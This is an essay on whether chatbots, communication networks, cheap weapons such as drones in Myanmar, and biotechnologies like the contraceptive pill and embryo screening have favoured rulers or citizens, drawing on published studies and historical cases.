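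Chatbots can also be censored. Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. Some of the Chinese models refused to answer about a third of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Someone who gets a smooth but incomplete answer may never notice that anything is missing, whereas they would know if a website were blocked.

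Propaganda is also becoming cheaper. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly written by government employees. Suppose a model wrote the same number of posts, each 50 tokens long (a token is about three quarters of a word), at 50 cents per million tokens:

448 million × 50 ÷ 1 million × $0.50 = $11,200

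A government that used AI to write propaganda would still need accounts that look real, but it would need far less labour. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website linked to Russian propaganda that started using an OpenAI model in 2023. The website then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in an experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

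Conversation may persuade people more than articles do. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also made the models less accurate. The participants had agreed to these conversations, and a ministry would find it harder to get people to talk politics with its chatbot. A government that blocks foreign chatbots could avoid this problem by shaping the chatbot people already use for homework and recipes.

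AI also helps governments discredit real evidence. Prakash warns that the lack of reliable information during Iran's blackout made it easier to dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated. In May 2026, police in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí arrested two online journalists who had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated, and the authorities used a new law against AI-generated disinformation, according to Vesteinsson.

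### What language models add for citizens

Chatbots give citizens translation, tutoring and clerical help that most could never have afforded. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that 13 percent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it also means chatbots added little for people who could already search freely. They might add more for someone whose language has few good websites, because a model can explain a foreign source in that language.

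Writing official documents may be a more important use of AI. Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI writing in 687,241 complaints Americans sent to a federal consumer agency. By late 2024, a model had probably written or edited about 18 percent of the text. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. This suggests that AI is helping people who would otherwise struggle to write such complaints, though even a well-written complaint works only if an official has to answer it.

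Nobody has measured rulers' and citizens' gains in the same country, and most of the evidence on citizens comes from democracies. In a dictatorship, the government can block a chatbot that runs on foreign servers as easily as it can block a newspaper. An open-weight model on a laptop would keep working during an internet blackout and could translate a leaflet or explain how to treat a wound, but it couldn't provide that day's local news.

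### What decides whom a network helps

The effect depends above all on who controls transmission. In Germany, radio went from hurting the Nazis to helping them within five weeks because the government owned the means of broadcasting. African governments had much less control over what people said to each other by phone. Governments understand the value of this control, and in 2025 Kyrgyzstan ordered every internet provider to send its international traffic through a single state company, which makes surveillance and shutdowns much easier.

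A network's effect also depends on whether rulers can switch it off for only some people. A government that must cut off everyone loses tax revenue, angers its supporters and, if Gohdes is right, deprives its own security services of information. Whitelists avoid much of this harm. They also make figures on internet access misleading, because a government can silence almost all users even in a country with millions of connected phones.

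Even an open network has little political effect if people have no grievance. Phones increased protest in Africa during recessions but not in good years, and free access changed little for comfortable students in Beijing. Iranians had plenty of grievances, which is why so many worked to get back online. But their government controlled the network and was willing to shoot, so it withstood the protests.

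Libertarians could reasonably conclude that people need connections their government can't switch off. Starlink is developing a service that works with ordinary phones, which would remove the need to smuggle in dishes, although governments could still jam it. But a company would control access to it, and in 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Supporters of the institutional view would rather make shutdowns illegal. Bangladesh's interim government reportedly did so in December 2025, and the country had its first year without a shutdown since 2016. No government has yet had to obey the ban while fearing it was about to fall.

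## Weapons: whether cheap arms protect freedom

Iran's protesters had phones and grievances, but the government had nearly all the guns. Orwell argued that common people have a chance only when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple. If he was right, an affordable weapon might have helped Iranians more than any satellite dish. The history of wars and revolts since gunpowder gives his claim mixed support.

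### Muskets for rebels and for kings

Orwell's best evidence comes from the eighteenth century. American colonists fought Britain with muskets. The enslaved people of Haiti also fought with muskets. They rose in 1791 and eventually defeated Napoleon's troops, who were weakened by yellow fever. But cheap muskets weren't enough to win a war. The Americans imported most of the gunpowder they used in the first years of fighting, and a French fleet trapped the British army at Yorktown in 1781.

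Russian rebels had muskets too. In 1773 Yemelyan Pugachev led Cossacks and peasants in a huge revolt against Catherine the Great and captured foundries that made cannon. Her army crushed the revolt within two years, and serfdom lasted until 1861.

Gunpowder had also helped kings become absolute rulers. Siege guns could knock down castle walls, and few nobles could afford them, so kings used them to subdue rebellious lords. Cheap muskets helped kings too, by letting them arm many peasants. By the 1690s Louis XIV of France had more than 300,000 soldiers. Orwell gave no test for deciding which weapon dominates an age. A defender of his could say that cannon dominated that age and muskets the next, but armies used both throughout.

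Orwell's forecast for the nuclear age was less accurate. He feared that the atomic bomb would rob "the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". By the United Nations' count, about 750 million people lived under colonial rule in 1945, and fewer than 2 million do today. In 1989 unarmed crowds brought down most of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, although the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads. Orwell was right that nuclear powers would avoid fighting one another directly, but a government can't use a nuclear bomb on a crowd in its own capital.

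He conceded that a new "method of fighting" might reverse the trend if it didn't depend on heavy industry. Guerrilla war partly fits this description. Rebels with cheap rifles wore down France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam, though the Vietnamese also received heavy weapons from the Soviet Union and China. The victors in Algeria and Vietnam then set up one-party states, so cheap weapons helped people expel a foreign ruler but did not protect them from the next government.

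### What rulers give in return for soldiers

A rival explanation is that freedom depends on how many soldiers a ruler needs, not on what their weapons cost. A king who relies on a few thousand professionals can ignore everyone else, but a government that needs a tenth of the population in uniform has to persuade people to serve, and may offer them votes or pensions in return. An anonymous Athenian argued similarly in the fifth century BC that ordinary people had power in Athens because they rowed its warships.

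In 1918, for example, towards the end of the First World War, Britain's Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Men who had served in the war could vote from 19, while conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied what made such large armies possible. They collected army and population figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, and analyzed the 443 cases in which one of these countries was at war in a given year. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 soldiers in the seventeenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth.

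The three scholars attribute the growth mainly to railways. Earlier armies had to live largely off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. France first made major military use of trains in 1859, during a war in Italy. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were about 2 million soldiers larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. The eighteenth-century average had been 1.6 percent. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

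Onorato and colleagues found no significant increase in army size across the great powers after 1789, although many scholars think the French Revolution created the mass army by inspiring people to fight for their nation. They did find a decline after 1970, when cruise missiles and other precision weapons let governments strike from far away. The share of people in the military fell back to roughly its level before 1859.

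Countries that wanted big armies might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect. However, the study cites research showing that governments expecting war usually took over existing railways instead of laying more track. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Excluding the two world wars also noticeably changes the railway results.

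This research helps explain why rulers needed so many soldiers, but it does not show whether the soldiers gained any rights. It tests the reverse, whether rights help a government raise an army. The share of people serving in the military was about 1.3 percentage points higher in democracies. This could reflect a bargain between rulers and soldiers, but people may also be more willing to fight for a government they chose.

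Some rulers got their soldiers without conceding much. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, three decades before it had an elected parliament, and Stalin raised one of the largest armies in history through propaganda and terror. Neither theory fits the record very well:

| Period | Orwell's rule predicts | The mass army argument predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteenth century: cheap muskets, fairly small armies | More freedom | Few concessions | Revolutions in America and France; serfdom survived in Russia |
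| 1914 to 1945: costly tanks and bombers, huge armies | Despotism | More rights | Wider voting rights in Britain; dictatorship in Germany and the Soviet Union |
| 1970 to 2000: costly missiles, smaller armies | Despotism | Fewer concessions | The number of democracies more than doubled |

The last row is a problem for both. Governments had expensive weapons and needed fewer soldiers, yet democracy spread faster than ever before.

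### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Even a government with expensive weapons needs people to use them, at least until machines can replace those people. The East German, Romanian and Chinese governments all had tanks, which Orwell considered tyrannical weapons, but in 1989 each still depended on its forces to act against protesters. In October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. In Romania that December, the army first fired on protesters and then changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. In Beijing that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square, but the Chinese government found other commanders, whose troops killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

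Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes how the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan first compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often, contrary to Chenoweth's expectations.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives a larger count, which runs to 2019. It covers 628 campaigns to remove a national leader or win independence, 565 of which had ended. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

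| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Partly succeeded, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns do better because far more people can join them. Soldiers, officials and business owners are more likely to have relatives or neighbours in a large and varied crowd, and some of them then stop cooperating with the government. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

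If defection matters this much, weapons could make things worse for rebels. Suppose 5,000 rebels with rifles fought an army of 100,000. They would face 20 soldiers each. A peaceful movement that persuaded 30 percent of the army to stay in barracks would remove 30,000 soldiers without a battle. Rifles could make that persuasion harder, because a soldier under fire has a reason to shoot back. Peace Science Digest reports that 68 percent of violent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 suffered mass killings, compared with 23 percent of nonviolent ones.

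But people often take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed, so violent campaigns may face harsher governments. Chenoweth finds that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after allowing for the type of government, its repression and its military strength, but statistical controls can't capture everything that leads people to choose violence. The data may also miss peaceful movements that the police crushed before they grew big enough to be counted, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

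Other critics object to the word "nonviolent", because many supposedly peaceful movements include people who throw stones or burn police stations. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. This weakens the case for strict nonviolence but gives little support to Orwell's rule, since the rioters mostly had no guns.

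The recent decline is harder to explain. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on marches and too little on strikes. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 percent since 2010. But armed campaigns also win much less often than they used to, even though rifles are still cheap, and smaller marches can't explain that. Governments may have become better at defeating every kind of opponent, and the superpowers armed far fewer rebels after the Cold War.

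### Drones and home-made guns in Myanmar

After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021, huge crowds across the country first protested peacefully. The security forces killed more than 500 people in two months, and too few soldiers changed sides to stop the killing.

Some of the first armed resistance came close to a literal test of Orwell's argument about the musket. In the hill town of Mindat, residents fought the army that spring with traditional hunting guns, many of them home-made. They held out for about three weeks, until the army attacked with artillery and helicopters.

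New resistance groups elsewhere also made their own guns. Even so, Arnold (2026) says in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* that their biggest difficulty was a severe shortage of small arms and ammunition. Home-made weapons helped people start a rebellion but were far too weak to take fortified bases from an army of about 350,000.

Small commercial drones made a much bigger difference. *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by the conflict-tracking group ACLED, dates the resistance's first reported drone attack to December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes in over 600 places. Drones let the resistance, which had no planes, attack from the air, and videos of the attacks helped it raise money and recruit.

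The resistance made its largest gains after October 2023, when three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027, an offensive in the north-east. Arnold reports that these armies probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones. Other groups then attacked elsewhere, and in the first eight months of 2024 the resistance took nearly a hundred towns. By the end of that year it held over 40 percent of the country, while the army had firm control of only 21 percent, according to BBC estimates that Arnold cites.

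Drones were only part of the reason the offensive succeeded. The three ethnic armies had decades of experience, planned together and used artillery they captured during the offensive. The government's army was exhausted after nearly three years of fighting and short of recruits because so many people hated it. Arnold thinks drones were essential to the offensive but did not replace other weapons. He also doubts that the war would have reached its present scale without drones.

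### How the army caught up

The army had neglected small drones because it already had jets. After its defeats, it copied the rebels, buying 2,000 to 3,000 commercial drones from China in mid-2024 and setting up a directorate for drone warfare that July. It also installed better Chinese and Russian jammers at most of its major bases to cut the link between drones and their operators.

China also helped the army by restricting the trade in drones and parts in late 2024, at the army's request. The rebels had bought most of theirs from Chinese companies. According to ACLED, a drone that had cost the rebels $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* quotes Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report, as saying that the rebels "cannot compete against the military".

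Myanmar's army also began conscripting young people in February 2024, and sent at least 70,000 conscripts into its offensives the following year. It carried out 1,134 airstrikes between January and May 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023. Drones increasingly guided these strikes, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025). ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* notes that airstrikes and the deaths they caused had already set an annual record by the end of September 2025.

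The army retook several important towns and highways in the summer of 2025, but not most of the territory it had lost. *Myanmar*, an overview from the Singapore research school RSIS, calls that year a "strategic stalemate". The Arakan Army, an ethnic force in the west, took nearly all of Rakhine State and set up its own government there.

The army's recovery has harmed many civilians. ACLED recorded 191 people killed by military drone strikes up to May 2025, at least 158 of them civilians. Drones had first helped people rebel against the army, but by early 2026 the army was carrying out most of the drone strikes. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* counted 55 strikes in the first eight weeks of that year. The army carried out 40 of them, and 26 of those hit civilians, displacement camps, hospitals or schools.

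The war in Myanmar was still undecided in late 2026. A military-backed government took office in April after elections that its opponents rejected. In September, *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (YAC News, 2026) reported that the resistance held over a third of the country. That month the resistance said it had attacked an air base at Mandalay with drones, which forced the city's international airport to close (Rising, 2026, *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base at Mandalay*).

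According to state media, the army captured a major resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south in November (ABC News, *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kachin rebels cut one of the army's supply routes in the north-east (DVB, *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State*, 2026). In Rakhine, the army had made little progress after three months of attacks (Myanmar Now, *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway*, 2026).

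The army still doesn't have enough willing soldiers. *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (Karen News, 2026) reports that the army turned to small attack drones near the Thai border in November, partly because it had lost so many infantry. Drones can help the army take a town, but Arnold doubts that they can replace the troops it would need to hold the countryside.

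### The argument for an armed citizenry

Many libertarians conclude from reasoning like Orwell's that citizens should own weapons so that rulers have to fear them. James Madison, later president of the United States, made a numerical case for this idea in 1788. He calculated that the country could support a standing army of at most 30,000 men, who would face state militias of nearly half a million, or about 17 armed citizens for every soldier.

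Modern armies are far better armed than those of Madison's time, so today's advocates usually claim only that armed citizens can make repression dangerous for the people who carry it out, even if they can't defeat the army. If police plan 10,000 night-time arrests and one household in 50 shoots back, the police face 200 gunfights. Some officers might refuse to go, so guns could sometimes encourage the defections that Chenoweth considers important.

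Some historical cases support the idea that cheap arms protect freedom. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying Japan, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears and guns, partly to prevent revolts. In Athens, Tennessee, in 1946, armed war veterans besieged a jail where a corrupt sheriff's deputies had taken the ballot boxes. The deputies surrendered, and the veterans' candidates took office. But the veterans were fighting a county political machine, and neither the state nor the federal government sent troops to defend it.

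The Libertarian Institute's *George Orwell's Case Against the Atomic Bomb* (2025) applies Orwell's reasoning to expensive weapons. It calls his argument "decidedly libertarian", although he was a socialist, because only a wealthy government could pay the roughly $30 billion in today's money that the bomb took to develop. The essay argues that governments should give up nuclear weapons. It also rejects the optimism of libertarians such as Andreessen, describing technology as "often the handmaiden of authoritarianism".

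Critics of the argument for armed citizens usually reply that cheap weapons serve warlords and militias just as well. When Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, rival warlords fought over the country with weapons that were easy to get. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white men overthrew the elected city government, which included Black officials, and killed dozens of Black residents, perhaps more. Iraqi households owned large numbers of guns under Saddam Hussein, yet he ruled for 24 years.

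Libertarians can answer that the people of Wilmington did not have equal access to weapons, because white merchants had refused to sell guns to Black customers. In the 1960s, guns did protect freedom in Louisiana, where a Black group called the Deacons for Defense used them to defend civil rights workers from the Ku Klux Klan when the police would not. Even with equal access, though, guns give more power to whichever side is better organised and more willing to kill, which may not be the side that wants freedom.

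Both arguments apply to Myanmar. Civilians had very few legal guns before the coup, which made it much easier for the army to crush the protests. But the army has since armed irregular forces of its own, the Pyusawhti, according to StrategyPage's *Myanmar* (2026). Territory the army has lost is also not necessarily free. The Arakan Army has taken most of Rakhine from the military, and human rights groups accuse it of killing civilians from the Rohingya minority.

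### Why the answer to a weapon matters so much

Orwell's rule works best in Myanmar between December 2021 and mid-2024, when the rebels had a cheap weapon and the army had no good way to stop it. His condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it" explains much of what happened next. Suppose a rebel drone could once make ten successful attacks before the army brought it down, and now makes only two. With ACLED's prices, the cost of each attack rises from $300 to $3,125:

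$3,000 ÷ 10 = $300

$6,250 ÷ 2 = $3,125

The numbers of attacks are invented, but they illustrate how a response can matter more than the price. The higher price alone would have raised the cost only to $625.

Governments can counter a cheap weapon without developing another weapon. Orwell's rule is about weapons that are both cheap and easy to make, and commercial drones are cheap but hard to make. People could make a musket almost anywhere, whereas the rebels' drones were cheap because Chinese factories made them in huge numbers. China could therefore weaken the resistance by stopping drone shipments at the border. Conscription and the bombing of villages also helped the army, and neither depended on drone design.

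This condition can make the rule impossible to disprove, since anyone can explain a failed revolt by saying that the government had an answer. A fairer test would be to predict how long a new weapon will keep its advantage. In Myanmar the advantage lasted about two and a half years, which was long enough to change who controlled much of the country but not to remove the army from power. Orwell wrote about whole ages of democracy and despotism, but cheap weapons may now create opportunities that last only a few years.

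The rebels are also learning to counter the army's weapons. In September 2026 the Arakan Army used electronic warfare to bring down military drones near a besieged air defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Some of the drones were carrying food and ammunition to the soldiers trapped inside the base.

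## Biotechnology: reproductive choice, genetic identification and engineered pathogens

Many libertarians are more confident about biotechnology than about weapons, partly because a contraceptive pill gives a woman more control over her own life, while a drone gives its owner power over other people. But a government can also force birth control on a woman, and parents can make genetic choices for a child who has no say.

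### Bailey's case for private choice

According to the Cato Institute's announcement of a forum on *Liberation Biology* (2005), its author, the libertarian science writer Ronald Bailey, wants scientists, doctors and individual citizens to deal with the uncertainties of biotechnology, and politicians to stay out. Patients would accept or refuse each treatment based on their own values.

In a debate published as Reason's *Who's Afraid of Human Enhancement?* (2006), Bailey imagined a family reunion in 2100 at which a healthy 150-year-old plays touch football with her great-great-grandson. He called this the opposite of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where controllers breed people to order, because members of the imagined family would choose for themselves how to manage disease and depression.

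Bailey makes his fullest political argument in *The Case for Enhancing People*, published in The New Atlantis in 2011. People disagree about what makes a good life, and since nobody can prove their own answer, he thinks nobody may impose it on others, even by majority vote. Liberal states leave religion to individuals for this reason, and he wants them to do the same with enhancement, which means raising abilities above the normal level.

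Bailey points out that nobody has ever consented to being born or to the genes they inherited. He thinks parents can presume a child's consent to any genetic change almost everyone would want, such as a stronger immune system or 20 more IQ points. The New Atlantis' *Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology* describes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection that people can reject what their parents taught them, but not the genes their parents picked, so they may never feel fully free or equal to their parents. Bailey replies, following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, that how someone got their genes doesn't affect their moral status. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much power parents should have.

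Bailey also worries that governments might force enhancement on people who object. If smarter citizens make the whole economy more productive, voters may want to make enhancement universal, as they did with literacy and vaccination.

### Storey and Lewis on power over others

Benjamin Storey, a political scientist, replied to Bailey in *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos*, published in The New Atlantis. He thinks a majority can coerce people without passing a law. Once most parents choose their children's genes, refusing could become as unacceptable as refusing to vaccinate. Bailey had cited the Amish as proof that people can opt out of modern technology. Storey answers that this is little reassurance if couples who conceive in the ordinary way become as marginal as the Amish.

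Prenatal testing gives some idea of what might happen. Denmark has offered screening for Down syndrome to all pregnant women since 2004, and more than 95 percent of those who receive a diagnosis choose an abortion. Women can legally refuse both the screening and the abortion. The high rate could reflect the pressure Storey describes or simply what most Danish parents want.

Storey also argues that a child's genes must come either from nature or from other people's decisions. If parents control the genes, the child becomes freer from nature but less independent of other people. He takes this idea partly from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943).

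Lewis considered the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use them in peacetime, but sellers and governments can withhold them, and aeroplanes and radio also make people targets of bombs and propaganda. He concluded that humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". He thought this also applied across time. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it liked, it would rule everyone who came later, and a few hundred planners would make that generation's decisions.

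In notes published as *Ayn Rand's marginalia on C. S. Lewis, The Abolition of Man* (1995), the novelist, whose work inspired many libertarians, angrily asked whether curing people of tuberculosis and smallpox made them weaker. Her question is fair, since vaccination wiped out smallpox without putting the survivors under anyone's control. But Lewis had said that each advance makes people both stronger and weaker, and his point about withholding applies to any drug that only one company makes.

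Bailey's stronger reply is that earlier generations have always determined later ones' genes through their choice of partners, and that our descendants will have better tools than ours for changing what they dislike. This makes permanent rule by one generation unlikely, although it is little help to someone who must live with the genes her parents chose. Millions of parents would also decide separately in Bailey's system, without central planners.

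### Fukuyama's case for regulation

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks separate decisions can be dangerous too. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a talk about his book of the same name, he argued that information technology had spread power and needed little regulation, but that biotechnology might not be so benign. He described labour camps as a crude way to change human behaviour and warned that brain science might provide much more effective ones. He also feared that rich parents would enhance their children first and turn social advantages into genetic ones. Thomas Jefferson had written that nobody is born with a saddle on their back for others to ride, and Fukuyama thought genetic engineering could make this false.

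Bailey answers that political equality never depended on biology. Slavery and aristocracy flourished when nobody was enhanced, and changes in political ideals, not in genes, caused their decline.

In *Gene Regime* (2002), Fukuyama proposed banning the cloning of children and regulating most other human biotechnology, so that it would be used to cure disease rather than enhance healthy people. He thought too much money was involved for the industry to police itself, with American biotech companies spending nearly $11 billion on research in 2000. He accepted that some people would evade the rules, but compared this to murder, which nobody wants to legalise even though it still happens. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?*, he wanted a new agency with authority over privately funded research as well. *Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, a law review article, finds his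 fears more persuasive than his plan for governing the technology in a liberal democracy.

Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, debated Fukuyama in *The clone wars* (2002). He argued that nobody could draw a clear line between therapy and enhancement, since a drug that slowed ageing would also prevent cancer and dementia. In Reason's *Biotech Tyranny* (2002), his second contribution to the debate, he said that outlawing benefits that injure nobody "is tyranny". He would accept minimal oversight to keep the child safe.

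The line is blurred, as Stock says, but governments already draw lines like it. Fukuyama's example is Ritalin, which doctors may prescribe for attention deficit disorder but not for enhancement or fun. Whether private reproductive choices injure nobody is a harder question, and there is now good evidence on it.

### The pill and women's careers

The contraceptive pill is a good test of Bailey's case because American women gained legal access to it at different times. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1960, but until the late 1960s no state let doctors prescribe it to an unmarried woman below the age of majority, usually 21, without her parents' consent. By 1972 most states had lowered that age to 18. A woman born in 1951 could legally get the pill at 18 in Maine but had to wait until 20 in Maryland.

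Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used these differences between states and birth years to estimate the pill's effects. They concluded that early access led women to marry later and helped more of them train for professions. Women were 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. Almost half of female graduates born in 1950 married before age 23, compared with fewer than 30 percent of those born in 1957.

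The pill made a long course of study less risky. Goldin and Katz cite annual pregnancy rates of 12 percent for typical users of condoms and 3 percent for typical users of the pill. Over a three-year law degree, the chance of at least one pregnancy would be:

condoms: 1 − 0.88³ ≈ 32 percent

pill: 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9 percent

The pill also helped women indirectly, because when most people marry later, a woman who spends her early twenties studying still has plenty of potential husbands to choose from. In *More Power to the Pill* (2006), the economist Martha Bailey found that access to the pill before 21 also reduced early births and increased the number of women in paid work.

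Later research has weakened these findings. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, concluded that legal abortion, not the pill, let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, used corrected dates for the state laws and newer statistical methods, and found no reliable effect of the pill on whether women finished college, but couldn't rule one out. She also found that trends in college completion already differed between states before they legalised abortion, which makes abortion's effect on education hard to measure as well.

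It therefore isn't clear how much of the change in women's careers the pill caused. But whether the pill or abortion mattered more, women gained control over childbearing when governments removed restrictions, as the access claim predicts. Lewis was also right that others could withhold contraceptives. Massachusetts banned their sale to unmarried people until the Supreme Court overturned its law in 1972, and some women pretended to be engaged to get a prescription.

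### When the state makes the decision

China's government used birth control to restrict reproductive choice, limiting many couples to one child from 1980 to 2015. In 1983 alone, by official figures, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, many of them under pressure from local officials with quotas to meet.

The pressure was especially severe in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office reported a rate of 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people there in 2018, compared with about 32 in China as a whole. It found credible indications of coercion.

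China's use of contraception to limit births is some evidence that a technology's design can favour rulers or citizens. A woman can stop taking a pill without telling anyone, so a government that relied on pills would need her cooperation every day. China relied mainly on sterilisation and intrauterine devices, which keep working whether or not the woman agrees. For years its standard device was a steel ring without the usual string, which made it hard to remove without a doctor. A libertarian can still fairly say that the state was the danger and contraception was its tool.

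### Why sex selection troubles both sides

Cheap ultrasound let parents learn the sex of a fetus, and many in Asia aborted girls because they wanted sons. In 2002, Fukuyama gave China's ratio as 117 newborn boys for every 100 girls. The natural ratio is about 105. If every girl later marries a man of her own age, the share of men left without a wife is:

at the natural ratio: 5 ÷ 105 ≈ 5 percent

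at China's ratio: 17 ÷ 117 ≈ 15 percent

In 2019 Fengqing Chao and her colleagues estimated that sex selection had prevented about 23 million female births worldwide since 1970, nearly all of them in China and India.

This is a problem for Bailey because no government ordered it. Couples' private choices together left millions of men unable to marry. Reason's *Two Cheers for Ronald Bailey's Liberation Biology* quotes an otherwise friendly review of his book that makes this objection. It notes Bailey's answer that the problem hasn't arisen in the United States, but says the principle should still concern us. The choices were often not very free either, because husbands and in-laws pressured many women to produce a son.

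Sex selection also poses a problem for those who want regulation. Stock pointed out that China's longstanding ban on it had failed. He added that the one-child policy made matters worse, because parents who had a daughter couldn't try again for a son. Strict enforcement can also mean questioning women about why they want an abortion, which many people who worry about sex selection would hate to see.

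Both sides cited South Korea as evidence. According to official figures, 116.5 boys were born there per 100 girls in 1990, and the ratio returned to normal by about 2007. Fukuyama credited the government for beginning to enforce its ban on telling parents the sex of the fetus. Stock, in his last reply in Reason, said Korea's success showed that societies can wait until a problem appears before regulating.

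Fukuyama is probably right that enforcement helped, but Koreans' preference for sons also faded as the country grew richer and women's position improved. In 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban, partly because so few parents still wanted to choose their child's sex. Stock's advice to wait has a serious drawback, because correcting the ratio did not help the boys already born into the unbalanced generation.

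### Embryo screening today

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose between embryos before a pregnancy begins. Laboratories can identify an embryo's sex with almost complete certainty and detect many diseases caused by a single gene. Since 2025, American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight have also openly sold predictions of traits that depend on thousands of genes, including height and intelligence. US federal law doesn't limit which traits parents may select.

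Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list. But in December 2025, The Guardian reported that some British patients were obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight. This fits Stock's 2002 warning that bans would mostly reserve screening for people rich enough to get around them.

For intelligence, the benefit is still small. The expected gain from picking the highest-scoring embryo is roughly:

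gain = average lead of the best embryo × spread of the trait × √(share of variation predicted ÷ 2)

The division by two is there because siblings differ less than strangers do. With five embryos, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if the test predicts 5 percent of the variation:

1.16 × 15 × √(0.05 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.8 points

In a 2019 study, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the tests of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points. A test that predicted 20 percent of the variation in IQ would raise the gain to about 5.5 points. Differences this small won't divide humanity into the rulers and ruled that Fukuyama feared, especially since many IVF patients have only a few healthy embryos. Parents can choose a child's sex far more reliably, and many American clinics let them.

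Editing embryos could eventually have much larger effects, since parents could add genes that neither of them has. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies in 2018, and a court sent him to prison for three years. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, but the edits did not come out as planned. Even if we presume, as Bailey would, that the children would want this resistance, it doesn't follow that they consented to a failed experiment.

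### DNA that frees people and DNA that tracks them

Genetic identification has freed some wrongly convicted people. The Innocence Project, a legal group, counted 375 people in the United States cleared by DNA evidence between 1989 and 2020. They had spent an average of 14 years in prison, and 21 had been on death row.

In Argentina, the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 took an estimated 500 babies from prisoners, most of whom it killed, and gave many of the children to families close to the regime. The babies' grandmothers formed a group to look for them. Ordinary paternity tests need a parent, so the American geneticist Mary-Claire King helped the group use mitochondrial DNA instead. This DNA passes almost unchanged from mother to child, so a grandmother's sample can match her daughter's missing baby even if both parents are dead. Argentina set up a national genetic bank in 1987, and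 by July 2025 the group had found 140 of the children.

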